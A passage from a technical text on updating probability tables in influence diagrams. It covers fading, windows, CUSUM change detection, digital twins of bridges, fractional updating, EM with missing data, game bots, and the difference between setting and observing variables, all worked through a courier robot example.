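Suppose the building's owner installs a slow automatic door on the short route, and the chance of arriving on time through a clear corridor falls from 0.9 to 0.6. After "quiet", the short route is now worth 5.57 and the long one 7.0, so the robot should always take the long route. Until its estimate of that chance falls below 0.767, it loses 0.8 units of utility per trip on average. If the column already holds 100 cases with a proportion of 0.9, the robot needs about 80 new ones to correct its policy. If it holds 1,000, the robot needs about 800, which take almost 1,700 trips to collect, and it loses over 1,300 units of utility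 in that time.

Fading limits the weight of old evidence. Before adding a case to a column, the agent multiplies all the column's counts by a factor q slightly below 1:

$$\alpha_k \leftarrow q\,\alpha_k + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the case is in state } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The multiplication leaves the proportions as they were and reduces only the sample size, so the new case counts for more. Ringgaard and Thomsen (2004), in *Strategic Cooperation in First-Person Shooters*, explain the rule in a report on game bots that use an influence diagram to decide which part of a base to defend. The sample size changes from s to qs + 1 with each case, so after n cases it is

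$$q^n s + \frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

As n grows, this approaches 1/(1 − q), which is 10 for q = 0.9 and 100 for q = 0.99. In the aHUGIN program, the user specifies the largest sample size M that a table should reach, and the program sets q = (M − 1)/M.

If the robot with counts of 10 and 2 arrives late again, ordinary counting gives 10 and 3, with a mean of 0.769, just above the limit. Fading with q = 0.9 gives 9 and 2.8, with a mean of 0.763, just below the limit, so only the robot that fades its counts abandons the short route.

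The choice of q is a compromise between noise and speed. In the long run, a faded estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes, in which the outcome i cases ago has weight (1 − q)qⁱ. If the true probability p is constant, the variance of this average is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

After n new cases, the share of the estimate that still comes from older evidence is qⁿ. For p = 0.9, these formulas give:

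| Rule | Standard deviation in a steady world | Old evidence left after 10 cases | Old evidence left after 100 cases | Cases needed to correct the policy after the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading, q = 0.9 | 0.069 | 35% | 0.003% | 6 |
| Fading, q = 0.99 | 0.021 | 90% | 37% | 59 |
| No fading, 1,000 old cases | 0.009 | 99% | 91% | 800 |

The last column assumes that arrivals occur at their average rate and that the faded columns have reached their limiting sample size.

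With q = 0.9, the robot corrects its policy after only about 13 trips and loses about 10 units of utility. But its estimate also reacts to chance. Two late arrivals in a row lower it from 0.9 to 0.73, which is enough to change the policy, and in a stable world both trips in a pair of clear trips will be late one time in a hundred. With q = 0.99, it would take 16 late arrivals in a row to change the policy. The error is also hard to undo, because the robot then gets no more cases for that column, and fading doesn't change the estimate without new cases. Too much noise therefore harms the courier more than one would expect from the standard deviations.

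Olesen and colleagues tested fading on a small medical network with 10,000 simulated cases per experiment. In one experiment, the probability that a patient smokes declined steadily. With ordinary counting, the estimate fell further behind the true value as the sample size grew. When they switched to fading after the first 1,000 cases, the estimate followed the decline almost correctly with a maximum sample size of 1,000, but fluctuated more around the true value with a maximum of 100. They concluded that the maximum should not be too low.

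Their program also allows a different setting for each table. For the courier, it would make sense to fade the corridor table, since crowding may vary with the season, and to let counts accumulate in the sensor's table if the sensor is reliable.

The memory of a faded column is measured in cases, so the number of trips it covers depends on how often the column comes up. With q = 0.99, a memory of 100 cases covers about 200 trips for the short route through a clear corridor but 1,250 trips for the short route through a crowd. The agent could instead fade every column on every trip. The column for the short route through a crowd would then settle at a sample size of about 8 with q = 0.99. With q = 0.9 its sample size would be less than one, so a single case would determine most of its estimate.

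Fading reduces the prior counts too. If the robot has a late count of 2 and then arrives on time 50 times in a row, fading with q = 0.9 reduces the late count to about 0.01, and the estimated chance of being late falls to about 0.1%. A simple correction is to fade only the part of each count that exceeds its starting value, so that a column without recent evidence returns to its starting values.

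### Windows, resets and mixtures

A sliding window is the most direct way to forget. The agent keeps the last W cases of each column and counts only those. *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (2025), which combines forecasts of where vehicles will go, gives a road trip from Boston to Pittsburgh as an example of a changing environment, where the learner should concentrate on a recent window of data. The paper does this by fading, multiplying its running totals by a discount factor at each step.

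A window of 19 cases has the same variance in a steady world as fading with q = 0.9, and a window of 199 has the same variance as q = 0.99. Fading reacts faster to a change because it gives the newest cases the most weight. After the door appears, fading needs about 6 cases to correct the policy with q = 0.9 and about 59 with q = 0.99, compared with about 9 and 89 for the matching windows. But after 19 cases, the shorter window contains no cases from before the door appeared, while fading with q = 0.9 still gives them 14% of the weight. A window also has to store its cases so that it can drop the oldest one, whereas fading needs only the counts.

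Both methods keep some noise for ever, even if nothing changes. An agent can avoid this by accumulating counts as usual and cutting them back only when recent cases no longer fit the table. One standard way to detect this is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. For the courier's door, the robot could test whether the chance of being late through a clear corridor has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. It keeps a running total, adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for each late arrival and ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for each arrival on time, and never lets the total fall below zero. If nothing has changed, the total tends to fall. After the change, it rises by 0.31 per case on average. With an alarm at 5, the robot detects the change after about 16 cases, and false alarms are at least 148 cases apart on average.

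The robot must choose the alarm level and decide what to do after an alarm. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, criticise fixed alarm thresholds because they do not account for the cost of late or unnecessary warnings and may trigger an alarm only after damage has occurred. Their method sets the risk level at which to close a bridge by minimising the expected total cost, and revises that level as monitoring data arrive.

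The courier's losses support the same conclusion. If the robot misses a change, it loses 0.8 units per trip until it detects the change. If a false alarm resets the column to one count of each kind, the estimate becomes 0.5, so the robot always takes the long route and loses 0.64 units per trip. It is safer to keep the proportions after an alarm and reduce the sample size to, say, 10. The robot then continues to use the short route while the next few cases show whether the change was real.

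Forgetful-Bayes, one of the rules that *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) compares in simulations, mixes the current posterior with the initial prior at each step, with weights γ and 1 − γ. In effect, the agent allows a small probability that the world has just started afresh, without explicitly deciding whether a change has happened. Suppose the robot has counted 90 on-time and 10 late arrivals and mixes in a 1% share of the flat prior with counts of 1 and 1. After three late arrivals in a row, the flat part has a weight of 66%, because it predicted them much better. If the next arrival is on time, the weight falls back to 31%, so a false alarm does not erase what the robot had learned. The disadvantage is that the distribution is no longer a single Dirichlet, and exact updating adds another component at every step.

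None of these methods is ideal if the same conditions keep returning. A university corridor may be crowded in term and nearly empty in the holidays, and a robot that fades its counts has to relearn the difference several times a year. Adding a node for the season as a parent of the corridor would work better, because each season's column would keep its counts while the other was in use. If the agent cannot see the season, it has to infer it, as with the type variable for the wheels. Mancinelli, Torzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference*, give such a mechanism for detecting changes and adapting to the context to agents that represent competing firms deciding how much to produce. These agents also learn their preferences from their interactions, so their equivalent of the utility table changes too.

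### Digital twins that learn transition tables

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical asset, such as a bridge or a drone, that uses sensor data to stay up to date and helps decide how to manage the asset. Many twins contain a transition table, which gives the probabilities of the asset's next condition for each combination of current condition and action. It is an ordinary conditional probability table whose parent variables come from the previous time step.

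Designers usually fix this table in advance. Li and colleagues note that maintenance planning generally assumes known transition models and does not update them with new monitoring data. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026), for example, takes its repair probabilities from engineering judgement. It proposes gradually replacing them through Bayesian updating, using the observed result of each repair. In an earlier project, *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins* (2024), a drone's digital twin did update its model in operation, refining its beliefs from sensor data and recomputing its policy.

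*Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dirichlet update to a simulation of the Hörnefors railway bridge in Sweden. Each time a train crosses, neural networks estimate from the vibrations where the bridge is damaged and how badly. The digital twin then adds the latest change in condition to its counts, recomputes the best policy for the rest of the bridge's life, and chooses between doing nothing, restricting heavy trains, a minor repair and a complete repair.

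The twin distinguishes 37 conditions: undamaged, or one of six levels of damage in one of six regions. With four actions, a full transition table would have 148 columns of 37 entries each, and a simulated lifetime has only 60 steps. Varetti and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of the damage changing by zero, one or two levels depends on the action and not on the current level. This leaves three counts for each of three actions, while the complete repair has a fixed result. Pooling the counts gives up local independence, since a change at one damage level is evidence about all the others. They consider this reasonable when the action matters more than the current condition or when data are scarce. If damage spreads faster once it is severe, however, the shared counts would underestimate how fast it spreads in the worst conditions.

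In 100 simulated runs, the twin that learned earned 17% more reward than one that kept its initial table. Neither let the bridge fail. Learning barely changed the twin's average accuracy in tracking the damage (93.6% compared with 93.15%), so the gain came from better planning. Most of it probably came from minor repairs, for which the prior gave a probability of 0.41 to an improvement of two levels, while the simulation used about 0.75. The initial probabilities for doing nothing and for restricting trains were already close to those in the simulation. The prior had the weight of 22 observations, so ten minor repairs would typically raise the estimate only to about 0.52, but the twin could still gain from a partly corrected table.

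For planning, the twin uses the most probable value of each distribution instead of its mean. The courier's column with counts of 10 and 2 has a mean of 0.83 but a most probable value of 0.9, because prior counts of 1 do not affect the most probable value. In the bridge's prior for doing nothing, the probability that the damage worsens by two levels is 0.19 by the mean and 0.17 by the most probable value. The difference disappears as cases accumulate, but while counts are small, using the most probable value slightly lowers the twin's estimate of the probability of severe deterioration.

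Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2025), in *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference*, simulated the same bridge with a twin that can also pay for a more accurate inspection. The twin uses a form of fractional updating, spreading each case over the possible conditions before and after the action rather than treating its best guess about the damage as certain. It then multiplies the result by a learning rate of 0.1, so each case adds only a tenth of a count. This has the same effect on the proportions as making the prior sample size ten times larger, so it slows learning but does not make the twin forget. Over 80 steps, the twin adds at most eight counts to its table of damage levels.

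The paper's evidence for the value of learning is one 80-step run. With learning, the twin postponed its third maintenance from step 52 to step 74 and needed fewer inspections. It waited until it estimated the loss of stiffness at 65–75%, whereas previously it had acted at 55–65%. The simulated bridge fails at 80%, so the delay saves money but leaves a smaller margin, and a single run cannot show how often it would end in failure. The paper's larger comparison used twins with learning switched off, and 72 of 200 runs failed without inspections while none failed with them.

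Neither bridge twin fades its counts. In Varetti and colleagues' simulation, each action's true probabilities stay essentially the same throughout a run, so forgetting would only have added noise, although they present their method as a way to track changing conditions. They list forgetting mechanisms, time-varying deterioration rates and abrupt changes as future work. The omission matters little over 60 steps because the counts stay small. If a real bridge began to deteriorate faster with age, a twin that had counted thousands of train crossings would be as slow to adapt as the courier with its 1,000 old cases.

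## Updating from cases with missing observations

To add a case to its counts, an agent has to know which column the case belongs to and which state occurred. A courier that follows the best policy does not know the corridor's state on 44% of its trips, so plain counting does not work for those cases.

Some gaps come from faulty equipment, such as a camera that fogs up or a log that loses an arrival time. Others come from the agent's own actions, as when the courier takes the long route. Bauer, Koller and Singer (2013) argue in *Update Rules for Parameter Estimation in Bayesian Networks* that gaps should be expected more generally, because a running system gets its cases from people's questions, and nobody needs to ask about a case they have fully observed.

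### Fractional updating

Fractional updating divides the count for a case among the places where it might belong, in proportion to their probabilities. The agent enters what it observed into the diagram, uses its current tables to compute the probability of each combination of states that it did not see, and adds those probabilities to the counts. For state k in column j of a table:

$$\alpha_{jk} \leftarrow \alpha_{jk} + w_{jk}, \qquad w_{jk} = P(\text{state } k,\ \text{column } j \mid \text{case})$$

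If the agent saw everything, one of these numbers is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule becomes ordinary counting.

Suppose the courier robot's camera fails on a trip. The sensor reads "quiet", and the robot takes the short route and arrives on time, but it does not know whether the corridor was crowded. The corridor and sensor tables hold their true values, and each of the short route's two columns in the arrival table has counts of 1 and 1.

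1. After "quiet", the corridor is clear with probability 6/7 and crowded with probability 1/7.
2. Both arrival columns give 0.5 for "on time", so the punctual arrival does not change those probabilities.
3. The robot adds 6/7 of an on-time arrival to the column for a clear corridor and 1/7 to the column for a crowded one.
4. The estimates become (1 + 6/7)/(2 + 6/7) = 0.65 for clear and (1 + 1/7)/(2 + 1/7) = 0.53 for crowded.

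The robot also adds 6/7 and 1/7 of a count to the corridor table, and the same fractions of a count for "quiet" to the two columns of the sensor's table.

This is close to the exact answer but not equal to it. Either the arrival belongs to the "clear" column, whose counts should then be 2 and 1, or it does not, and the counts should stay at 1 and 1. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the correct distribution for a column is a mixture of these possibilities:

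$$p(\theta_j \mid \text{case}) = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\text{Dir}(\alpha_j + \text{one count for } k) \;+\; \Big(1 - \sum_k w_{jk}\Big)\,\text{Dir}(\alpha_j)$$

For the "clear" column, the mean is 6/7 × 2/3 + 1/7 × 1/2 = 0.643. The next incomplete case splits every part of the mixture again. It also links the columns, because an arrival that belongs to one cannot belong to the other. Heckerman notes that summing over every possible completion of the records is intractable when many observations are missing. Thirty trips with an unseen corridor have more than a billion possible completions.

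Olesen and colleagues keep a single Dirichlet distribution for each column and choose the one that best matches the mixture. They first give it the mixture's means. With m for the old means, s for the old sample size and w for the total probability of the column, these are

$$m_k^* = \frac{s\,m_k + w_k + m_k(1-w)}{s+1}$$

A Dirichlet with fixed means has only its sample size left to adjust, so they choose the size that makes the average variance of the states equal to the mixture's. For the courier, the two methods give:

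| | Short, clear: mean | Short, clear: sample size | Short, crowded: mean | Short, crowded: sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fractional updating | 0.65 | 2.86 | 0.53 | 2.14 |
| Matching the mixture | 0.643 | 2.65 | 0.524 | 2.01 |

The means hardly differ. The sample sizes differ more, and fractional updating's are too large in both columns.

### False confidence

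The error is largest when a case contains no information about a node's state. Suppose the robot takes the long route but its log has no arrival time. The robot knows which column of the table applies but not which state occurred, so fractional updating divides one count among the states in the column's current proportions. The estimate stays the same, but the sample size rises by one.

Ringgaard and Thomsen give the example of a player who counts the hands that opponents choose in rock-paper-scissors, with one column for men and one for women. If the player learns that an opponent is a man but never sees his hand, the sample size of the men's column still rises from 12.8 to 13.8. After a thousand such cases, correcting a mistake in the column would take a huge number of cases in which the player does see the hand.

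The courier robot starts with an incorrect probability of 0.85 for the long route and a prior sample size of 20, and it needs about 7 recorded arrivals to correct the error. If 100 trips with lost arrival times come first, the sample size is 120 and the robot needs about 38 recorded arrivals, losing 0.64 units of utility on each.

The exact mixture does not have this problem. When the fractions match the column's current proportions, the mixture equals the distribution the agent started with. An agent can therefore compare the fractions with the proportions and skip the update if they match. Matching the mixture's variance has the same effect without a separate test, and it also handles cases that carry some information. In the heart disease network of Spiegelhalter and colleagues, one column gives the chance of a thickened heart wall in babies with a particular disease. If the hospital knows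 the disease but has only a fairly reliable report about the heart wall, the case adds 0.86 to the column's sample size. If the disease is itself only 76.5% certain, the case adds about 0.64. Over 141 cases in which nobody recorded the true state of the heart wall, the method reached about 80% of the total sample size that complete records would have given.

A case with a missing observation can reduce the sample size. Suppose the courier robot has counts of 1 for "crowded" and 9 for "clear", its sensor reads "busy", and it takes the long route. The estimate of crowding rises from 0.10 to 0.12, but the matched sample size falls from 10 to 9.1 because the surprising reading makes the old estimate less certain. Fractional updating gives the same mean but raises the sample size to 11.

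Ringgaard and Thomsen advise leaving out the empty cases. Where complete cases are too rare for that, they recommend fading, because it limits the sample size. But fading does not remove the false counts. Each empty case still replaces some of the real evidence with a copy of the current estimate.

### Expectation-maximization

Fractional updating divides each case once, using whatever tables the agent has at the time. If those tables are bad, the division is bad too, and it stays in the counts. Expectation-maximization, usually shortened to EM, goes back and divides the old cases again. It repeats two steps:

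1. In the expectation step, the program divides every stored case among its possible completions, using the current tables, and adds up the fractions.
2. In the maximization step, it computes new tables from these expected counts, to which it can add the prior counts.

On the single trip with the broken camera, the first round gives 0.65 and 0.533, the same as fractional updating. These estimates make a punctual arrival more likely in a clear corridor, so the second round assigns 0.88 of the arrival to the clear-corridor column instead of 0.857. The estimates settle at 0.653 and 0.528. The change is tiny for one case, but it can be large when the robot has divided a thousand cases using poor initial values.

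*Hard and Soft EM in Bayesian Network Learning from Incomplete Data* (2020) explains that EM converges because each round increases the probability of the observed data, which has an upper limit. However, EM may reach only a local maximum, and the quality of the result depends on the starting tables. EM also returns one set of tables with no sample sizes, so the agent has to estimate the tables' uncertainty separately.

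EM can also be slow, because every round runs inference on every stored case. Bauer and colleagues tested it on a network for monitoring ventilators in intensive care, with 2,000 simulated cases. The first phase of improvement took about 40 rounds, or 80,000 runs of inference. They shortened it to about 20 rounds by moving the tables 1.8 times as far in each round as EM would. This version is guaranteed to converge only if it starts near a maximum, but in their experiments it also converged from random starts. It sometimes reached a different maximum from ordinary EM, either better or worse.

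In long stretches of their runs, the fit to new cases got worse while the fit to the training cases kept improving. A better overall fit also did not mean smaller errors for every variable of interest. Both results are a warning for anyone who uses the tables to make decisions. Corani and De Campos (2011), in *Improving parameter learning of Bayesian nets from incomplete data*, criticise the usual practice of running EM several times and keeping the tables with the highest likelihood, which they say overfits and ignores the other plausible tables. They got better estimates by averaging over the candidates or by choosing the least committed one, which has the highest entropy.

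Prior counts help with the same problem. In the heart disease network, 12 of 13 babies with one disease had a positive report for a thickened heart wall. The most probable table gave the condition a probability of 1.000 in that disease, compared with 0.959 for the posterior mean and 0.965 for updating one case at a time. An estimate of exactly 1 causes the same problem as a starting count of zero.

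### Learning from each case once

EM needs all the old cases, which an agent may not want to store or reread after every trip. *Sequential Update of Bayesian Network Structure* (2013) describes an incremental version, which relies on two long runs of cases from the same source being similar. For each new case, the program computes the expected counts, adds them to its store and revises its tables immediately, without rereading old cases. Accumulating the counts this way is the same calculation as fractional updating, which can therefore be seen as EM that reads each case once.

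Bauer and colleagues derive an online rule that keeps no counts, only the tables and a learning rate η:

$$\theta_{jk} \leftarrow \theta_{jk} + \frac{\eta}{P(\text{column } j)}\Big[P(\text{state } k,\ \text{column } j \mid \text{case}) - \theta_{jk}\,P(\text{column } j \mid \text{case})\Big]$$

If a case gives no information about the node's state, the two terms in the brackets cancel and the estimate does not change. The rule keeps no sample size that such a case could inflate, so it avoids false confidence. Its weakness is that it divides by the column's probability, so one case can move the estimate for a rare column a long way. With η = 0.05, one outcome moves the estimate for the short route through a clear corridor about 10% of the way toward that outcome. The corridor is crowded on only 8% of trips, so one outcome in that column moves the estimate 63% of the way. If η were larger than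 0.08, the estimate could go below 0 or above 1.

Bauer and colleagues leave open whether η should stay fixed. If η falls as cases accumulate, an established table becomes harder to change, as it would under Bayesian updating, whereas with a fixed η the influence of old cases keeps shrinking, much as it does with fading.

| Method | What the agent stores | Accuracy | Work for each new case |
|---|---|---|---|
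| Exact mixture | Every part of the mixture | Exact | Grows exponentially |
| Matching the mixture | Counts | Exact means after one case, approximate later | One run of inference |
| Fractional updating | Counts | Approximate, with sample sizes too large | One run of inference |
| EM | All cases | Finds a maximum, possibly a local one | Many runs for every stored case |
| Online rule with rate η | Tables only | Approximate, and noisy for rare columns | One run of inference |

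Heckerman also lists Gibbs sampling, which fills the gaps with random draws from the current tables, draws new tables based on the completed cases, and repeats. The average over enough rounds approaches the exact answer, but the method is also slow and needs the old cases.

### Bias from the agent's own choices

An easy alternative to these methods is to ignore cases with missing observations. The courier robot would then update the corridor table only on trips when it saw the corridor. Under the best policy, these are the short trips, which all follow a "quiet" reading. The corridor is crowded on one in seven of them, so the estimated probability of crowding approaches 0.14 instead of 0.4, no matter how many trips the robot makes.

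This error does not change the policy if the other tables are right, because 0.14 is just inside the limits of 0.111 and 0.667, but it does distort the robot's other calculations. The sensor appears to be worth 0.11 units per trip instead of 0.64, and always taking the short route appears to be worth 8.14 instead of 6.6. An owner who believed these figures might remove the sensor, and the robot would then take the short route every time.

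The long trips still provide evidence about the corridor, because each follows a "busy" reading. Suppose the robot knows the sensor's table. On 100 typical trips, it sees a crowded corridor on 8 and a clear one on 48, and it takes the long route after a "busy" reading on the other 44. Starting from an estimate of 0.14, it calculates a 40% chance that the corridor was crowded on each long trip. That adds 17.6 expected crowded trips to the 8 it saw, which raises the estimate to 0.26. Further rounds of EM give 0.33, 0.37 and 0.39, and the estimate settles at 0.4.

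Fractional updating converges to the same value as counting complete cases, but it corrects early errors more slowly. Making ten times as many trips removes 90% of an early error with complete cases, but only about 77% with fractional updating, because the robot uses its own wrong estimate to divide the long trips.

The repair works because the corridor's state is missing at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on things the agent recorded. The robot's route depends on the reading it recorded, and whether it sees the corridor depends on the route. *Efficient Algorithms for Bayesian Network Parameter Learning from Incomplete Data* (2014) gives formulas that estimate the tables directly from such data, without EM's repeated inference or its local maxima. But these formulas need some cases in which the corridor was visible after each reading, and the robot has none after "busy".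 It can fill that gap only with the sensor's table.

If the robot has to learn the sensor's table too, the same records fit many different worlds. They fix only two quantities. The sensor reads "quiet" in a crowded corridor on 8% of all trips and "quiet" in a clear one on 48%. There are three unknown probabilities to explain them, so any chance of crowding from 0.08 to 0.52 will do:

| Crowded | "Busy" if crowded | "Busy" if clear | Crowded after "busy" | Better route after "busy" |
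|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Short |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 | Short |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.73 | Long |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.95 | Long |

Every row predicts exactly the same records, so a million more trips under the same policy would not favour one over another. The row EM reached would depend on its starting point, and with prior counts the choice of row would depend on those counts, not on the data. The robot needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test of the sensor or some trips through the corridor after "busy", which a later section on exploration discusses.

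Olesen and colleagues had the same problem with their network of chest diseases when they hid all but four variables. The simulated records showed that smokers often had breathing trouble, but not whether bronchitis was the reason. The program learned the link between smoking and breathing trouble correctly, but only by overestimating how many smokers had bronchitis and underestimating how often bronchitis causes breathing trouble. With fading and a maximum sample size of 100, the estimates drifted to an extreme where every patient with bronchitis was short of breath.

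Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest removing a node that the agent will never observe and learning the smaller graph. The courier could drop the corridor and let arrival depend directly on the reading and the route. It would then learn from its records that after "quiet" the short route succeeds with probability 0.81 and the long route with probability 0.7, which is all it needs to choose between them. The column for taking the short route after "busy" would keep its prior value and prior sample size, so the table would at least show that the courier had learned nothing about that case.

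Their method also transfers the prior counts to the new table. If the columns for the short route had prior sample sizes of 6 for a clear corridor and 4 for a crowded one, the method uses the sensor's probabilities to redistribute them as 5.6 for "quiet" and 4.4 for "busy", keeping the total at 10.

Some observations are not missing at random even when the agent records all its choices. Suppose people in the crowd block the robot's camera on half of the short trips through a crowded corridor, and the camera never fails in a clear one. If the robot fills in the missing observations as though the failures did not depend on crowding, its estimated probability of crowding after "quiet" settles near 0.09 instead of 0.14, even with a correct arrival table. The modeller can add a node for camera failure with the corridor as its parent, so that a blocked view becomes evidence of a crowd. The agent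 must then learn that node's table or get it from another source.

### A game agent that updates its own diagram

Ringgaard and Thomsen faced most of these problems at once in their student project at Aalborg University. They built bots for *Team Fortress Classic*, a shooting game in which one team tries to take a flag from the other team's base. Each time a defending bot enters play, it solves an influence diagram to choose a type of fighter and one of five zones to guard. The utility is −100 if an attacker takes the flag and 0 otherwise. The tables that matter most give the chance that an attacker gets through a zone alive, given the number of defenders of each type there.

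They had first planned a separate node for the bot. That node would have required the probability that an attacker gets through a zone while the bot is elsewhere, which the bot cannot observe directly. They therefore counted the bot as one more defender in the zone. This lost any information about the bot's individual skill, but the bot could fill the resulting columns from its own fights.

The bot learns from two kinds of case. It records a sensor case when it enters a zone and sees which teammates are there. Comparing this with its earlier guesses about where they all were shows how reliable those guesses are. It records a combat case after a fight, which is evidence about the attacker's chance of getting through. Neither kind provides evidence about the other's tables, so Ringgaard and Thomsen added switches to the diagram that block the irrelevant updates. Without them, every look around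 a zone would have made the bot more confident about fights it had not seen.

What the bot learns from a combat case depends on how the fight ended. If the defenders kill the attacker, the bot knows the outcome. If the attacker kills the bot and no other defender is in the zone, the attacker must have got through. But if the attacker kills the bot while teammates are still fighting, the bot is out of play and never learns who won.

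When the bot died, they substituted its current estimate of how the remaining teammates would do without it. In their example, the bot is an engineer fighting beside one heavily armed teammate. It believes that an attacker gets past the pair with probability 0.6 and past the teammate alone with probability 0.8. If the bot dies, it should therefore count the attacker as having got through with probability 0.8. Hugin, the program they used, did not update in quite this way, so they drew a random number and recorded a definite outcome instead. The printed rule has its comparison the wrong way round and would record a success for the attacker only 20% of the time, instead of the 80% stated in the text. With fading at q = 0.975, one recorded success for the attacker raises the estimate for the pair from 0.60 to 0.62. If the bot keeps dying in the same position, this estimate approaches 0.8, meaning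 that the bot's presence makes no difference, and the bot will eventually choose another zone.

The workaround adds a whole count for each random outcome, even though the bot did not see how the fight ended, so it produces the same kind of false confidence described above. The substitute probability also ignores any damage the bot did before it died, so it probably understates how much the bot helped.

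The bot's position biases its records, as the courier's route does. The bot meets only attackers who survived all the earlier zones. If it used this evidence, its estimates of the chance of surviving those zones could only rise. Ringgaard and Thomsen discarded the evidence and updated only the zone where the fight took place. In effect they ignored the incomplete cases, which was safe because the bot then learned about each zone only from fights inside it.

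Each test ran for 12 to 24 hours. The bots started with prior sample sizes of 20 and tables that made every defended zone look almost impossible to cross, so that they would try many positions. Fading limited the sample sizes to 40.

| Defenders and attackers | How the defenders decided | Flag captures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | At random | 700–800 |
| 1 against 3 | Learned diagram | 500–600 |
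| 2 against 6 | At random | Over 450 |
| 2 against 6 | Learned diagram | About 260 |
| 2 against 6 | Learned diagram, predicting where teammates are | About 230 |
| 4 against 25 | Learned diagram | About 420 |
| 4 against 25 | Learned diagram, predicting where teammates are | Just over 250 |
| 4 against 25 | The same, and always asking teammates where they are | About 100 |

The single learning bot let in about 30 captures in the first half hour, as many as a bot choosing at random, and 20 to 25 per half hour after an hour and a half. The pair of learning bots went from about 25 captures per half hour to 6 or 7. In the first half hour they did worse than random, because their starting tables made them avoid each other. When Ringgaard and Thomsen restarted a pair with tables from an earlier run, it did considerably better than a pair with untrained tables, so the improvement came from learning.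 But random choice is a low standard, and Ringgaard and Thomsen did not compare the bots with a sensible fixed strategy.

An earlier series with four defenders isolated the effect of the workaround for unseen outcomes by comparing it with a cruder rule that counted every death of the bot as a success for the attacker. The bots that used the workaround reached a good strategy sooner, but their final strategy was no better. The cruder rule must have made the tables too pessimistic, but apparently not by enough to change which positions looked best.

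The bots defended better when messages filled in missing observations than when they had to estimate them. In the last row of the table, bots that always knew where their teammates were let in fewer than half as many captures as bots that only predicted their positions. The comparison does not separate the benefit to decisions from the benefit to learning, because better knowledge of teammates' positions improves both. Ringgaard and Thomsen also gave each message a utility penalty and let the bots ask only when the expected gain in utility was higher. They set the penalty so that the bots exchanged about half of the possible messages. These bots let in about 125 captures, significantly fewer than bots that exchanged half of the messages at random. A similar rule for deciding when to answer a teammate's question did no better than answering at random.

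## Separating the effect of an action from the reasons for choosing it

The courier's arrival table should give the chance that the robot arrives on time if it takes a given route. A record of past trips gives the on-time rate when someone chose that route, which can differ because the person had a reason for choosing it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses the example of doctor visits. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who do not, but staying away would not make anyone healthier.

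### Setting a variable and observing it

An agent observes a variable when it learns the state that the world produced, whereas setting a variable means forcing it into a state. If the courier's sensor reads "busy" in normal operation, the corridor is crowded with probability 0.73. If a technician testing the sensor makes it display "busy", the probability stays at 0.4, because changing the display does not change how crowded the corridor is. If the technician makes it display "quiet", a robot that doesn't know about the test takes the short route expecting to earn 8.14, but earns 6.6 on average.

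Heckerman counts an action as setting a variable only if all the action's other effects follow from the variable's new state. Draining a car's battery counts as setting the battery to "bad", but blowing up the car does not, because it also empties the fuel tank, which a bad battery would not do.

Under his learning rule, if someone set a variable in a case, the agent removes the arcs into that variable for that case, leaves the variable's own table unchanged, and updates the other tables as usual. After the technician's test, the robot should therefore not update the sensor's table, but it can still learn about the corridor and the arrival.

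Suppose instead that a caretaker clears the corridor for ten test trips. These trips are good evidence about the sensor's readings in a clear corridor and about arrivals by the short route, but not about how often the corridor is crowded. If the corridor table had counts of 8 for "crowded" and 12 for "clear", adding the ten trips would lower the estimate of crowding from 0.4 to 0.27. Because 0.27 is below one third, a robot without the sensor would then switch to the short route and lose 0.4 units of utility per trip.

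Cooper and Yoo (2013), in *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*, show that the usual counting formula needs only one change. The count for a state includes only the cases in which the agent observed that state rather than set it, however the parents got their states. The robot sets its route, which is a parent of arrival, on every trip, so its trips count toward the arrival table as usual.

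### One trial shows one outcome

When the robot takes the short route and arrives late, it does not find out whether the long route would have been faster. Heckerman describes the same problem for someone deciding whether to quit smoking. There are four possibilities: the person gets lung cancer whether they continue or quit, in neither case, only if they continue, or only if they quit. Seeing the result of one choice rules out two of the four, and the person cannot go back and try the other choice.

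More trips do not solve this. A robot without the sensor can learn that it is on time on 66% of trips by the short route and 70% by the long one, but many combinations of outcomes fit those two rates:

| Share of trips | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time by either route | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| On time only by the short route | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| On time only by the long route | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
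| Late by either route | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the long route would have saved a late short trip | 100% | 70% | 12% |

The robot can assume that the two outcomes are independent. Heckerman points out that if this assumption is wrong, the agent will have the wrong relation between the outcomes but still have the right probability for each one. The robot needs only those probabilities to choose a route, and the expected utilities are 6.6 and 7.0 in every column. The relation matters if the owner asks whether a particular late parcel was the robot's fault. Schulte and Poupart call this a hindsight question and show that an agent cannot answer it from conditional probabilities alone, even if it learns from its own actions.

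### The dispatcher's log

Suppose a human dispatcher used to choose the courier robot's routes, and sent it by the short route only when they saw that the corridor was clear. The log contains the route and the arrival, but not the state of the corridor. In 1,000 trips, the robot took the short route 600 times and was on time for 540, a rate of 0.9. It took the long route 400 times and was on time for 280, a rate of 0.7.

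If an agent without the sensor trusts these rates, it always takes the short route. It expects to earn 9.0 per trip but earns 6.6, less than the 7.0 it would have earned on the long route. Adding the sensor would not help if the agent learned arrival directly from the reading and the route, because the logged short trips were on time at a rate of 0.9 after either reading.

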